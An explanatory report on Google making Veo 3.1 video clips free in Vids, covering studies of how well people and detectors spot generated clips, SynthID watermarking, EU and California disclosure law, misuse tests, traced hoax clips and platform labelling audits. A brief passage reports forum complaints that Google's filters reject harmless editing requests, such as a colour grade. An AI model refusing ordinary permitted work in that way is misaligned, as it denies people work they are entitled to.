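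The timing of the free offer suggests a response to OpenAI's closure of Sora, which may have affected when Google removed the charge or how heavily it advertised the change. But Google had put Veo 3.1 into Vids in February, a month before anyone outside OpenAI knew that Sora would close, so at least the technical work came first. The week after the Sora news, Google announced Veo 3.1 Lite and wrote of its "commitment to making video generation more available to developers". 9to5Google presented this as following from OpenAI's exit, though Google's announcement did not mention OpenAI.

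## Experiments on telling Veo clips from real video

In controlled studies, people shown a mix of Veo clips and real video judged between 54% and 81% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. They did best with close-ups of objects and filmed physics experiments, and worse with clips of people talking to a camera. Most AI models were less accurate than people.

Google also puts an invisible watermark, SynthID, into the clips it generates. Finding the mark is usually much better evidence than a viewer's impression, but failing to find it does not show that a video is real.

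### Close-ups with sound

*VideoASMR-Bench* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), originally titled "Video Reality Test", was the first test of Veo 3.1 and came out in December 2025. It used ASMR videos, which show small actions such as tapping, brushing or slicing fruit in close-up, with sounds that many people find relaxing. These are hard to fake because every touch needs a matching sound and viewers see the material up close.

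The team cut 1,500 real clips from popular YouTube videos. It made the fakes by giving Veo 3.1 Fast the first frame of a real clip and a written description of the action. Ten people, some of them researchers in video generation, judged equal numbers of real and generated clips, with sound whenever a clip had it. They weren't told how many were fake. They were right 81.25% of the time with Veo, compared with 91.25% for two open models, HunyuanVideo and Open-Sora 2.

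These accuracy figures are rough. They are all multiples of 1.25 points, which would fit 80 judgements per model and a margin of error of about nine points. The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine missed fakes and false alarms, but they don't match the accuracy figures. Someone who is right 91.25% of the time on an evenly split set can't have an F1 score below 90, yet the paper reports 74. Three of the four F1 scores for Google's Gemini 3 Pro are also identical to those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the two models' accuracy differs. The accuracy figures are probably more reliable.

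Wang and colleagues gave ten AI models the same task, using eight frames and the soundtrack from each clip. Gemini 3 Pro was right 77.9% of the time on the Veo set, close to the human result. The other nine scored between 51% and 58%, mostly because they called nearly everything real. In a related test without sound, four older models recognised 12.5% of Veo's clips as generated.

Adding sound raised the share of Veo clips the AI models recognised from 12.5% to 15.1%, and all the gain came from two Gemini models. Across Veo and Sora 2, accuracy rose by about five points. The human judges had sound throughout, so the study didn't measure how much it helped them.

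A visible label made far more difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 96% of Sora 2 clips that carried OpenAI's label, but only 25% of Sora clips without it. A high score on labelled clips may therefore show only that a model detects the label.

### People talking to a camera

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested clips that might be used for disinformation, in which one person talks to a camera or sits in a studio interview. They wrote descriptions of real videos, had Veo 3.1 and six other models generate new videos from them, and cut all the clips to five seconds without sound. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, labelled 30 clips per session as real or fake. Half were fake, including some from older collections of face swaps.

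The volunteers recognised 56 of the 118 Veo clips they saw, or 47.5%. They did better with Kling 3.0 (58.5%), Wan 2.6 (75.2%) and Grok Imagine (76.5%), so Veo produced the most convincing clips of the four commercial models.

The volunteers called 47.5% of Veo's clips fake, about twice the 24% rate for real clips, so they could tell the two apart to some extent even though they missed more than half of Veo's clips. The study's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", therefore overstates the result for Veo. It fits the open model LTX 2.3 much better. When that model started from a frame of real video, people called 25.2% of its clips fake, almost the same rate as for real ones.

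A viewer with this level of skill would still judge a social media feed poorly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clips come from Veo and the rest are real. At the rates in the study, the viewer would call about 48 of the Veo clips and 216 of the real ones fake, so more than four in five of the clips called fake would be real.

Software built to detect fakes did no better at first. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors that other researchers had trained on face swaps. They measured each by its AUROC, the chance, in percent, that the detector gives a random fake a higher fakeness score than a random real clip. Guessing would score 50. On Veo 3.1, the best detector scored 76.6, but the other eight scored below 50, so they tended to give clips of real people the higher fakeness scores.

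Old training data explains much of this failure. When the team retrained the best detector on clips from HunyuanVideo, its score on Veo rose to 95.6, even though the training data included no Veo clips. But the choice of training clips mattered, as training on clips from LTX 2.3 lowered the score to 73.0. A detector that works on today's clips may fail on clips from the next model.

### Physical scenes and a second look

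Two eye-tracking studies from largely the same team show how people find the mistakes in generated clips. In the earlier one, *Perceived authenticity drives gaze behavior when watching AI-generated videos of physical scenes* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 40 people tried to tell real clips from Veo 3 clips while a camera tracked their eyes. They were right 66.4% of the time, and did better on filmed physics experiments (70.8%) than on polished stock footage of subjects such as wildlife, food and sport (62.0%).

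In one Veo clip, an orange ball rolled quickly across the scene while a tennis ball slowly turned from green to brown. Viewers who thought the clip was real had looked mainly at other parts of the picture. People also moved their eyes differently when looking for fakes than when simply watching, so someone scrolling through videos at home would probably miss more than the participants did.

The later study, *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), used Veo 3.1. Another 40 people each watched 20 five-second clips of physical scenes, ten of them real and ten generated by Veo from the first frame of a real video. Participants watched every clip twice before answering and were right 78.4% of the time.

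The participants were different people, and the second viewing probably helped, so this result doesn't mean that Veo 3.1 is easier to spot than Veo 3. Participants mostly followed whatever was moving on the first viewing but often looked elsewhere on the second. In a clip of a dispenser filling a glass with juice, they watched the stream the first time and the liquid in the glass the second time. The level of the liquid never rose, which is the kind of physical error Veo did badly on in the benchmarks.

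### Larger groups and more ordinary scenes

Results were lower in a study that used a wider range of scenes and muted the clips. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 generated ones. Six of the generated clips came from Veo 3, and designers had chosen each from several attempts as the best. Participants recognised 43% of the Veo clips as fake, but they also called 36% of the real clips fake, including more than half of the real landscapes, so they could barely distinguish Veo from real video. With only six Veo clips, one or two unusually good ones could have changed the result.

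In the largest of these experiments, conducted in November 2025 and reported in *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 American adults each judged whether 18 muted clips of everyday health, environmental and entertainment scenes were real. Half of the clips were generated with Veo 3, Sora 2 or Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time, but the paper didn't separate the results by generator.

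Xue's team also asked participants how well they expected to do. The weakest quarter expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the best quarter expected 64% and got 82%. These results suggest that a viewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether a clip is generated. Overconfident participants were also more willing to share clips they believed were real, though the study doesn't show that overconfidence causes sharing.

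*Seeing is no longer Believing* (Sprenger, Vieira Sölter and colleagues, 2026), a student poster from Maastricht University, reports a lower accuracy of 52.4% on muted clips from Veo and OpenAI, again without separate figures for the two.

| Study | Generator | People | Fakes recognised | Real clips recognised | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Veo 3.1 Fast | 10 | – | – | 81.3% |
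| Shi and colleagues, two viewings | Veo 3.1 | 40 | – | – | 78.4% |
| Shi and colleagues, one viewing | Veo 3 | 40 | 64% | 69% | 66.4% |
| Xue and colleagues | Veo 3, Sora 2, Midjourney | 973 | 61.5% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Veo 3.1 | about 118 | 47.5% | 76.0% | 62% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3 | 87 | 43% | 64% | 54% |

In the last two rows, the overall figure is the average of the two columns before it, which is the score a viewer would get on an even mix of Veo and real clips. The 64% and 69% for Veo 3 in the one-viewing study rest on the assumption that half of the clips were generated.

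The results in the table differ more because of the clips and viewing conditions than because of the version of Veo. None of the studies tested Gemini Omni, the newer model in Vids.

Sound may also affect accuracy, because free Vids clips have it and three of the six studies in the table removed it. Muting removes mistakes such as badly timed lips, but also convincing voices. In *Real or Synthetic?*, Klein, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to compare real and generated clips with different combinations of picture and sound. Accuracy was highest when people had visual cues and lowest when they had only sound. The abstract does not name the generators, so the result may not apply to Veo, but it suggests that people would rarely identify a generated clip from sound alone.

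### How SynthID works

Software can detect a watermark even when a clip has no visible mistakes. When Google generates a clip, its software embeds a pattern of changes to the picture and sound that are too small for people to notice. A detection program looks for this pattern and reports a watermark if the match is close enough. Requiring a closer match produces fewer false alarms but misses more marked clips.

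A detector can confidently identify a watermark even when the clip is too damaged for the watermark's message to be read. Suppose the message is 100 bits long, each a one or a zero. In an unmarked video, the detector would get about 50 of them right by luck. If compression damages a marked clip so badly that only 75 bits are right, the message is unreadable, but luck alone would produce a match that good only about three times in ten million.

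Compression matters most because nearly every video goes through it. Websites recompress uploaded videos, discarding fine detail that can contain an invisible watermark. *COVER* (2026), which proposes another watermark, argues that earlier designs treated compression as one kind of damage among many. Its method places the message in the compressed latents of a video autoencoder, where it is more likely to survive than in fine pixel detail.

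Compression has damaged other watermarks in published tests. *SKeDA* (2026) reports that Video Seal, an existing system, recovered over 99% of its message correctly in the mildest test and about 75% in the harshest. SKeDA's own watermark reached about 80% when compression had shrunk the video to 1% of the size it has at the highest quality setting. SynthID's survival rate on a Veo clip depends on Google's design and threshold, so it can't be read from these figures. Cutting, cropping or changing the speed of a clip can also damage a watermark, and people sometimes succeed in removing one deliberately.

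### What a positive or negative result proves

Suppose somebody checks 10,000 videos. Google's tools made 1,000, generators without SynthID made another 1,000, and 8,000 are real. Suppose the SynthID detector finds 90% of the marks after ordinary sharing and wrongly reports a mark in one of every 1,000 unmarked videos. These rates are invented for the example.

| Origin of the video | Total | Mark found | No mark found |
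|---|---|---|---|
| Google's tools | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Other generators | 1,000 | 1 | 999 |
| Real | 8,000 | 8 | 7,992 |
| All | 10,000 | 909 | 9,091 |

Of the 909 videos with a reported mark, 900 came from Google's tools, so a positive result is right 99% of the time. Of the 9,091 videos without a reported mark, 1,099 are generated, so a negative result lowers the chance that a video is generated from 20% to about 12%. Most of those 1,099 videos never had a SynthID mark to detect.

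A positive result is less reliable where marked videos are rare. If Google's tools had made only 100 out of a million videos, the same detector would find 90 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only 8% of its positive results would be correct. A detector for general use therefore needs a false-alarm rate far below one in 1,000.

Even a correct positive result proves only that AI generated or edited some part of the video, not who made the video or whether it is misleading. A Vids user can insert an eight-second Veo clip into two minutes of real footage, and the finished video will contain the mark. A real recording with a generated soundtrack could contain it too.

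A SynthID mark may also come from a company other than Google. According to *SynthID AI Watermark Hits Google Search and Chrome at I/O 2026* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor MagicShot, NVIDIA has used SynthID for its own video models since January. The post also reports that OpenAI, the voice company ElevenLabs and the South Korean internet company Kakao are adopting it, with OpenAI starting with images. As more companies use the mark, a negative result will rule out more generators, but not those whose developers leave it out.

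### Where to check a clip

Anyone with access to the Gemini app can upload a video and ask whether Google's AI made it. According to Briefly's *Google's Gemini app can check videos*, the app checks both the picture and the sound for SynthID and gives the times where it appears. Those times are useful for a Vids project that mixes generated and filmed scenes. MagicShot reported in May that Google was also bringing SynthID checks to Search and Chrome.

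Asking a chatbot is no substitute for using the detector. In the ASMR test, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised only 17% of Veo's clips by appearance alone. Its answers would be much better if the app searched for the watermark first.

### The marks on free Vids clips

Free clips made in April very probably contained the SynthID watermark. Sarfraz and colleagues list it as a feature of Veo 3, and in July Google wrote of its new Omni clips in Vids that "every generated clip" includes it. Only subscribers could make Omni clips then, but Google has not indicated that it omits the watermark from free clips.

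It is less clear whether free clips also had a visible label in April. PiunikaWeb's *Google One AI Ultra users report Veo watermark appearing on videos* (2026), published in March, describes a visible mark that Google automatically added to Pro subscribers' videos and normally left off Ultra subscribers' videos. The article is weak evidence about Vids because it relies on a support forum reply and concerns a fault in Google's AI filmmaking tools.

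TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* (2026) reports that on 14 August Google added a switch to Gemini and Flow that lets users turn off visible watermarks, with Search to follow. It covers images, Omni videos and songs, except in countries where the law requires a visible mark. In the Gemini app, the switch is under "Media watermark" in the settings, according to Thurrott's *Google Gemini users can now hide watermarks on their AI-generated media*. Google did not list Vids among the products getting the switch, so Vids users may not have it.

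These watermark controls affect only the visible label. SynthID stays in the clip, and so does any C2PA metadata, a signed record of how the file was made. C2PA is an industry standard, and its record can hold more detail than a watermark, such as the name of the tool. But the record is stored alongside the picture rather than in it, so it can disappear when a website saves a new copy. Google's statement about C2PA covers media made in Gemini and Flow, so it doesn't establish whether files exported from Vids have the record.

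### What EU and California law require

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide video generators to mark their videos in a form that software can read, so that others can detect them as artificial. The mark must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other systems, as far as is technically feasible. This duty, in Article 50, took effect on 2 August 2026, but the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus gave generators that were already on the market until 2 December. Both dates have passed, so the duty now applies to both Veo 3.1, which was on the market well before August, and Omni 1.2, which came out in November.

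Besides requiring the hidden mark, Article 50 requires businesses and others who use AI professionally to tell viewers when a realistic video is a deepfake, with lighter rules for art and satire. This disclosure duty does not apply to someone making a birthday greeting at home.

California's AI Transparency Act has also applied since 2 August 2026, after the state postponed it from January. Providers of generators with more than a million monthly users must, as far as feasible, embed a hidden disclosure that identifies the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation. They must also let users add a visible label and offer the public a free tool for checking whether their system made or altered a file. The law doesn't require a visible label on every clip, so Google's August switch is compatible with that part of the law.

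From January 2027, California will also require large online platforms to detect standard provenance data in the files they distribute and show it to users. That will matter for clips with C2PA metadata, because few viewers will download a video and check the metadata themselves.

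## Misuse tests, reported incidents and figures on use

In a test that ended in October 2025, Google's Veo 3 refused 10 of 50 hateful prompts. Reporters and fact-checkers have traced false and violent clips to Veo, usually by a logo in the corner. The cases with known dates come from 2025, before Google offered free clips in Vids. None of the research described here measures the free offer's effect on misuse.

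### What Google forbids and what it blocks

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy applies to all its AI products, so it covers clips made in Vids. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini Omni Flash summarises the policy as barring users from doing anything dangerous or illegal, compromising the security of online services, making sexually explicit, violent or hateful material, or misleading people.

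Google can't fully enforce the rule against misleading people when it generates a clip, because a breach often depends on what the user does with the clip afterwards. A video of a flooded street could illustrate a short story or a false news report. Google's filters can't determine that later use, so they sometimes block a scene only because viewers might take it for real.

Google promises to block both harmful requests and harmful results in Veo, which means checking the prompt and then the finished clip. For Omni, it reports "advanced production filters" and attempts to provoke harmful output, both automated and by specialists from outside the development team. Omni's model card doesn't give the results of these tests. The card dates from May 2026, two months before Omni came to Vids, and doesn't list Vids among the products that use the model. Google probably uses similar filters in Vids,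 but it hasn't published how well they work.

The filters also seem to block harmless requests. In *Omni video editing instantly rejects harmless prompts in Flow and Gemini app*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reports that a request for a green colour grade was rejected as harmful, and others describe similar problems. A few complaints don't show how common this is.

Google's most specific rules are for personal avatars. When it launched them for paying customers in July 2026, it restricted them to adults, withheld them from much of Europe and allowed only the account holder's likeness. Bonggolto (2026), in *Google Vids just became a far more capable video maker*, describes the likeness limit as a protection against misuse. Google made the avatars free in November.

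To create an avatar, people must record themselves speaking a series of numbers, according to eWeek's *Google's Gemini Omni Wants to 'Create Anything' From AI Video Prompts*. This makes it harder to copy someone from an old photo and recording, since the recording is unlikely to contain the right numbers. Google stores the verified avatar in the user's Google account, and workplace administrators can turn the feature off.

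This check does not cover ordinary clips, where a prompt may describe a real person or an uploaded photo may show one. Google relies on its filters for those clips. The filters probably protect celebrities better than private individuals, because developers can train a filter to recognise a president's face but have no reason to train it to recognise a neighbour's. Google also held back speech editing when it launched Omni, according to its *Introducing Gemini Omni*.

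### What testers got Veo to make

TIME tested Veo 3 soon after its release, when a subscription that included it cost $249 a month. The model produced realistic clips of a Pakistani crowd setting fire to a Hindu temple, an election worker shredding ballots, and Palestinians gratefully accepting American aid in Gaza (*Google's Veo 3 Can Make Deepfakes of Riots, Election Fraud, Conflict*, 2025). All of the clips contained visible mistakes, but several experts thought such clips could lead to unrest or violence if someone posted them with a false caption during a breaking news event.

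In May 2025, a car drove into a crowd in Liverpool. To prevent racist rumours, the police quickly announced that the driver was white. A few days later, TIME used Veo 3 to make a video of a similar scene in the city, in which police surrounded a crashed car as a Black driver got out.

Google's safeguards stopped many other requests, especially about migrants or violence. Veo generally refused to show recognisable public figures, including Donald Trump and Elon Musk. It also refused to show a fictional hurricane, on the grounds that people might think it was real and panic. TIME didn't publish how many prompts it tried, so its examples don't show how often requests got through.

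After TIME contacted Google, the company began adding a visible watermark to Veo 3 videos. TIME found the mark very small and easy to crop out. Google said it had clear policies to protect users and that every Veo 3 clip already had an invisible SynthID watermark.

Google played down the risk of misinformation in its technical report on Veo 3. It argued that small errors made the videos recognisable as fake, and that the model's tendency to produce cinematic shots made it unsuited to imitating rough, everyday footage. These arguments are less reassuring now than they were in 2025, because in a 2026 experiment with muted clips of people talking to a camera, volunteers failed to recognise more than half of the Veo 3.1 clips as AI-generated.

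The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, gave the same 50 prompts to four video generators between 11 August and 6 October 2025 for its study *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*. One was Veo 3, which its analysts tested through the Gemini app. Some prompts were openly hateful, while others used coded phrases or referred to mass shooters and extremist groups. All four generators made a video of a visibly Jewish man operating a machine that controls the weather, which refers to an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

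In results announced on 24 October, ADL (2025) reported that Veo 3 refused ten of 50 prompts and made videos for the other 40. OpenAI's Sora 2 refused 30, but it may have had an advantage because ADL had shared some prompts with OpenAI after testing an earlier version of Sora. Sora 2 refused several of those. ADL's article does not include a response from Google.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran similar tests with false news claims. In *OpenAI's Sora*, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) asked Sora 2 for videos supporting 20 such claims, five of them from Russian disinformation campaigns. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) asked Nano Banana Pro, a Google image model, for pictures supporting 30 false claims. Google has used Nano Banana Pro in Vids to let people design custom avatars.

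| Test | Model | Prompts | Not refused, or false claim illustrated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADL | Veo 3 | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| ADL | Sora 2 | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| ADL | Sora 1 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| ADL | Hedra Character-3 | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| Rubinson and Chomnalez | Sora 2 | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Chomnalez and Rubinson | Nano Banana Pro (images) | 30 | 30 | 100% |

Sora 2 produced videos for 40% of ADL's prompts but 80% of NewsGuard's, although the two groups tested it within weeks of each other. The results therefore depend heavily on the choice of prompts, and Veo's 80% does not measure the share of all harmful requests it would fulfil. ADL counted a prompt as producing a video whenever the model did not refuse it, even if the video only partly matched the request.

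There appears to be no comparable published count for Veo 3.1 or Gemini Omni. The closest tests from 2026 cover still images. In October the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, repeated its spring tests of six image generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* that only one company had made real safety improvements. Ahmed (2026) adds in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that chatbots consistently argued against election conspiracy theories, but most couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. These results give little reason to assume that Google has improved its video filters since ADL's test, though it may have.

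### Clips that people traced to Veo

An eight-second video that went viral in June 2025 seemed to show a television reporter standing in the rain in Mexico City as a motorcyclist fell into a flooded pothole. Some viewers thought it was real news. Annie Lab's *False* (2025), a fact check from Hong Kong, identified it as a Veo clip by the visible logo in the bottom right corner and the SynthID watermark.

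The logo also appeared on videos from a YouTube channel that posted only generated clips of women being shot. YouTube removed the channel after reporters asked about it, according to 404 Media's *AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot*. Veo's filters had failed to block the clips, and YouTube, which Google also owns, had hosted them.

Two other cases had more serious consequences than the pothole clip, though the evidence that Veo made the videos is weaker. AI Incident Database's *Veo 3*, a page that summarises press reports, describes a fake street interview in which students opposed the impeachment of the Philippine vice president, Sara Duterte. Senator Ronald dela Rosa and the vice president's brother Sebastian, the mayor of Davao City, reportedly shared the video in June 2025, and it had millions of views. Later that month, an elderly Malaysian couple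 reportedly drove three hours to visit a cable car that existed only in a video. The database lists Veo 3 in both cases but doesn't explain how anyone identified it.

It was also unclear which tools had made the racist AI videos reported on TikTok. In July 2025, Media Matters' *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop* described Veo 3 as "apparently" the tool behind some of them. In October, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2025) found what looked like a Veo watermark on five videos, but in most cases it could not tell which generator had been used. TikTok removed 23 videos after the Bureau contacted it. Three of the accounts had made sales through TikTok's shop.

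These cases are a biased sample, because investigators can most easily trace clips that still have their identifying marks. If somebody crops out the logo and posts the clip to a small group, it is unlikely to appear in a database. Some clips attributed to Veo may also have come from a different model.

Checking whether media was AI-generated became easier in 2026 but wasn't always reliable. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, found that Gemini's SynthID check could mix up results within the same chat, a fault Google has since fixed. On 7 October, Google opened a website where anyone can check a picture or video. Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, reports that the site recognises only media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. In one test by Novak, Gemini wrongly identified a fully generated picture of two politicians with a McDonald's mascot as a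 real photo with the mascot added.

SynthID can show that a video came from a Google model, but even an accurate public result doesn't show whether someone made it in Vids, the Gemini app or Flow, or whether they paid. Google could presumably find out from its account records, but it hasn't published figures on this.

### How much generated video there is

The only figure for Vids is Google's statement in July 2026 that users had made "millions of videos" there in the past year. Free clips were available for only three and a half of those twelve months, and the total covers every kind of video made in the editor, so it doesn't show how many free clips people made or misused.

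To count generated videos on social media, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026 for *Drowning in AI Slop*. They searched for 15 words linked to public risks, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and five linked to AI. Three of the researchers examined a sample of 500 posts for signs of generation or manipulation.

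Of the 400 sampled posts from the risk searches, 43 (11%) were deepfakes, which the study defines broadly as realistic generated or manipulated material that could pass for authentic. The platforms had labelled only 14 of the 43. Across the whole sample, including posts from the AI searches, deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views. The true number of deepfakes may be higher, because the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of generation. But they chose the search words to find risky material, so 11% is not the share of deepfakes on these platforms as a whole.

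In the same study, 14 of the 141 posts that were AI-generated or made with 3D graphics, about 10%, had a small Gemini logo as their only visible AI mark. This is a rough measure of how often Google's tools appear, and the real share could be larger because many clips have no logo. The sample includes pictures as well as videos, and the logo doesn't show whether Veo, Omni or Vids was used.

An earlier audit by the research group AI Forensics found more generated material. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, the group looked at top search results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok in June 2025, and about a quarter of the results contained generated content. About half of the generated content on TikTok had a label, and less than a quarter of it did on Instagram. The two studies used different searches and definitions, so the lower figure in 2026 doesn't mean that generated content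 became rarer.

### How often platforms label it

Auditors can test labelling more directly by uploading material they know is AI-generated. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication about online deception, put 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms, which labelled 169 (33%). Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, Rijsbosch's team uploaded 17 files from ten tools and checked for labels after 24 hours.

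| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

The two tests used different files, so the table can't show exactly how much each platform improved, though Instagram's change is too large to dismiss easily. YouTube began detecting and labelling AI videos automatically in May. According to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*, creators can dispute most of these labels, but they can't remove labels from clips made with YouTube's own AI tools, such as Veo, or from files whose C2PA record shows that AI generated all of the content.

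Google's files did best in the September test. All four platforms labelled the Gemini video, and the three that received the Gemini image labelled that too. Each file still had its metadata, C2PA record, SynthID watermark and visible logo. A Vids video could still go unlabelled, because the exported file may not have all of these and YouTube might not count a project that combines generated shots with real footage as fully generated.

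This also helps explain why platforms labelled 61% of the test uploads but only a third of the deepfakes found in risk searches. People often edit, download and repost videos, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found that most of the original AI signals disappeared when platforms processed an upload. The signals used by Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools generally survived.

### Whether free clips add to the harm

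None of these tests, incident reports and audits separates the effect of free clips in Vids from that of other generators. Comparing misuse before and after 2 April 2026 would not isolate that effect either, because too much else changed that spring. Google released the cheap Veo 3.1 Lite to developers in the same week, OpenAI was closing Sora, and YouTube introduced automatic labels in May.

People could also generate video elsewhere. YouTube had offered Veo 3.1 in Shorts since January, and Sora 2 had been free to people with an invitation. In May, Google made Omni free for remixing Shorts, according to Android Authority's *Google's newest Gemini Omni model* (2026). The Mexico City clip and the Malaysian cable car video appeared when most people had to pay for Veo 3, so charging for a model doesn't prevent hoaxes, though it may make them less common.

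The monthly limit on free clips would hardly stop misuse by anyone who makes money from the clips. A channel that posts one eight-second clip a day needs about 30 a month, three times April's free allowance, but a developer could generate those clips with Veo 3.1 Lite for $12. The limit matters even less to political campaigns. Wright (2026), in *The First AI Slop Election Is Over. The Slop Isn't Going Anywhere*, cites a research group's estimate that Republicans and their allies spent $169 million on AI-generated ads for the 2026 midterms.

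A hoax may need only one clip. The pothole video was eight seconds long and would have used a tenth of the monthly allowance in April. Any extra harm from free access is therefore most likely to come from people who act on impulse to fool a local group or humiliate someone they know, and who would not have paid for a subscription. The press would rarely report such cases, so the lack of documented incidents involving free Vids clips is weak evidence that the clips are harmless.

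Julia Smakman of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told TIME in 2025 that safety filters were proving insufficient. In Smakman's view, the only effective way to keep deepfake videos from spreading misinformation was to restrict access to the models and pass laws requiring them to meet safety standards. Google Vids widens access by offering Veo 3.1 free to everyone with a personal account.

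Others worry about a more general loss of trust. In *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026), Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, an organisation that works against deceptive AI, argued that Sora had made it normal for people to doubt what they saw online, whether comedy or war footage, and that "the consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone". People can also doubt real videos. In 2025 a post with 2.4 million views on X accused a journalist of sharing an AI-generated video of an aid site in Gaza, but a BBC journalist later confirmed that the video was authentic. If Gregory is right, even harmless free clips add a little to the doubt, an effect that would not appear in any list of incidents.

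The case for free access is that most people want to make ordinary videos. This is plausible but untested, because Google hasn't published a breakdown of what people make in Vids. Google suggested greeting cards, animated flyers and promotions for small businesses, and early Veo 3 users made short films and joke advertisements. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, warned TIME about propaganda that enrages large numbers of people, but also saw benefits in letting people make their own films or rehearse stressful situations.

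The two sides disagree partly over what to compare free Vids clips with. The clips clearly make deception easier than it would be if there were no video generators. But people could already use other generators in April 2026, and compared with those, free Vids clips probably added little for organised groups and somewhat more for casual users, who got a capable model in a familiar editor without having to pay or look for another service.
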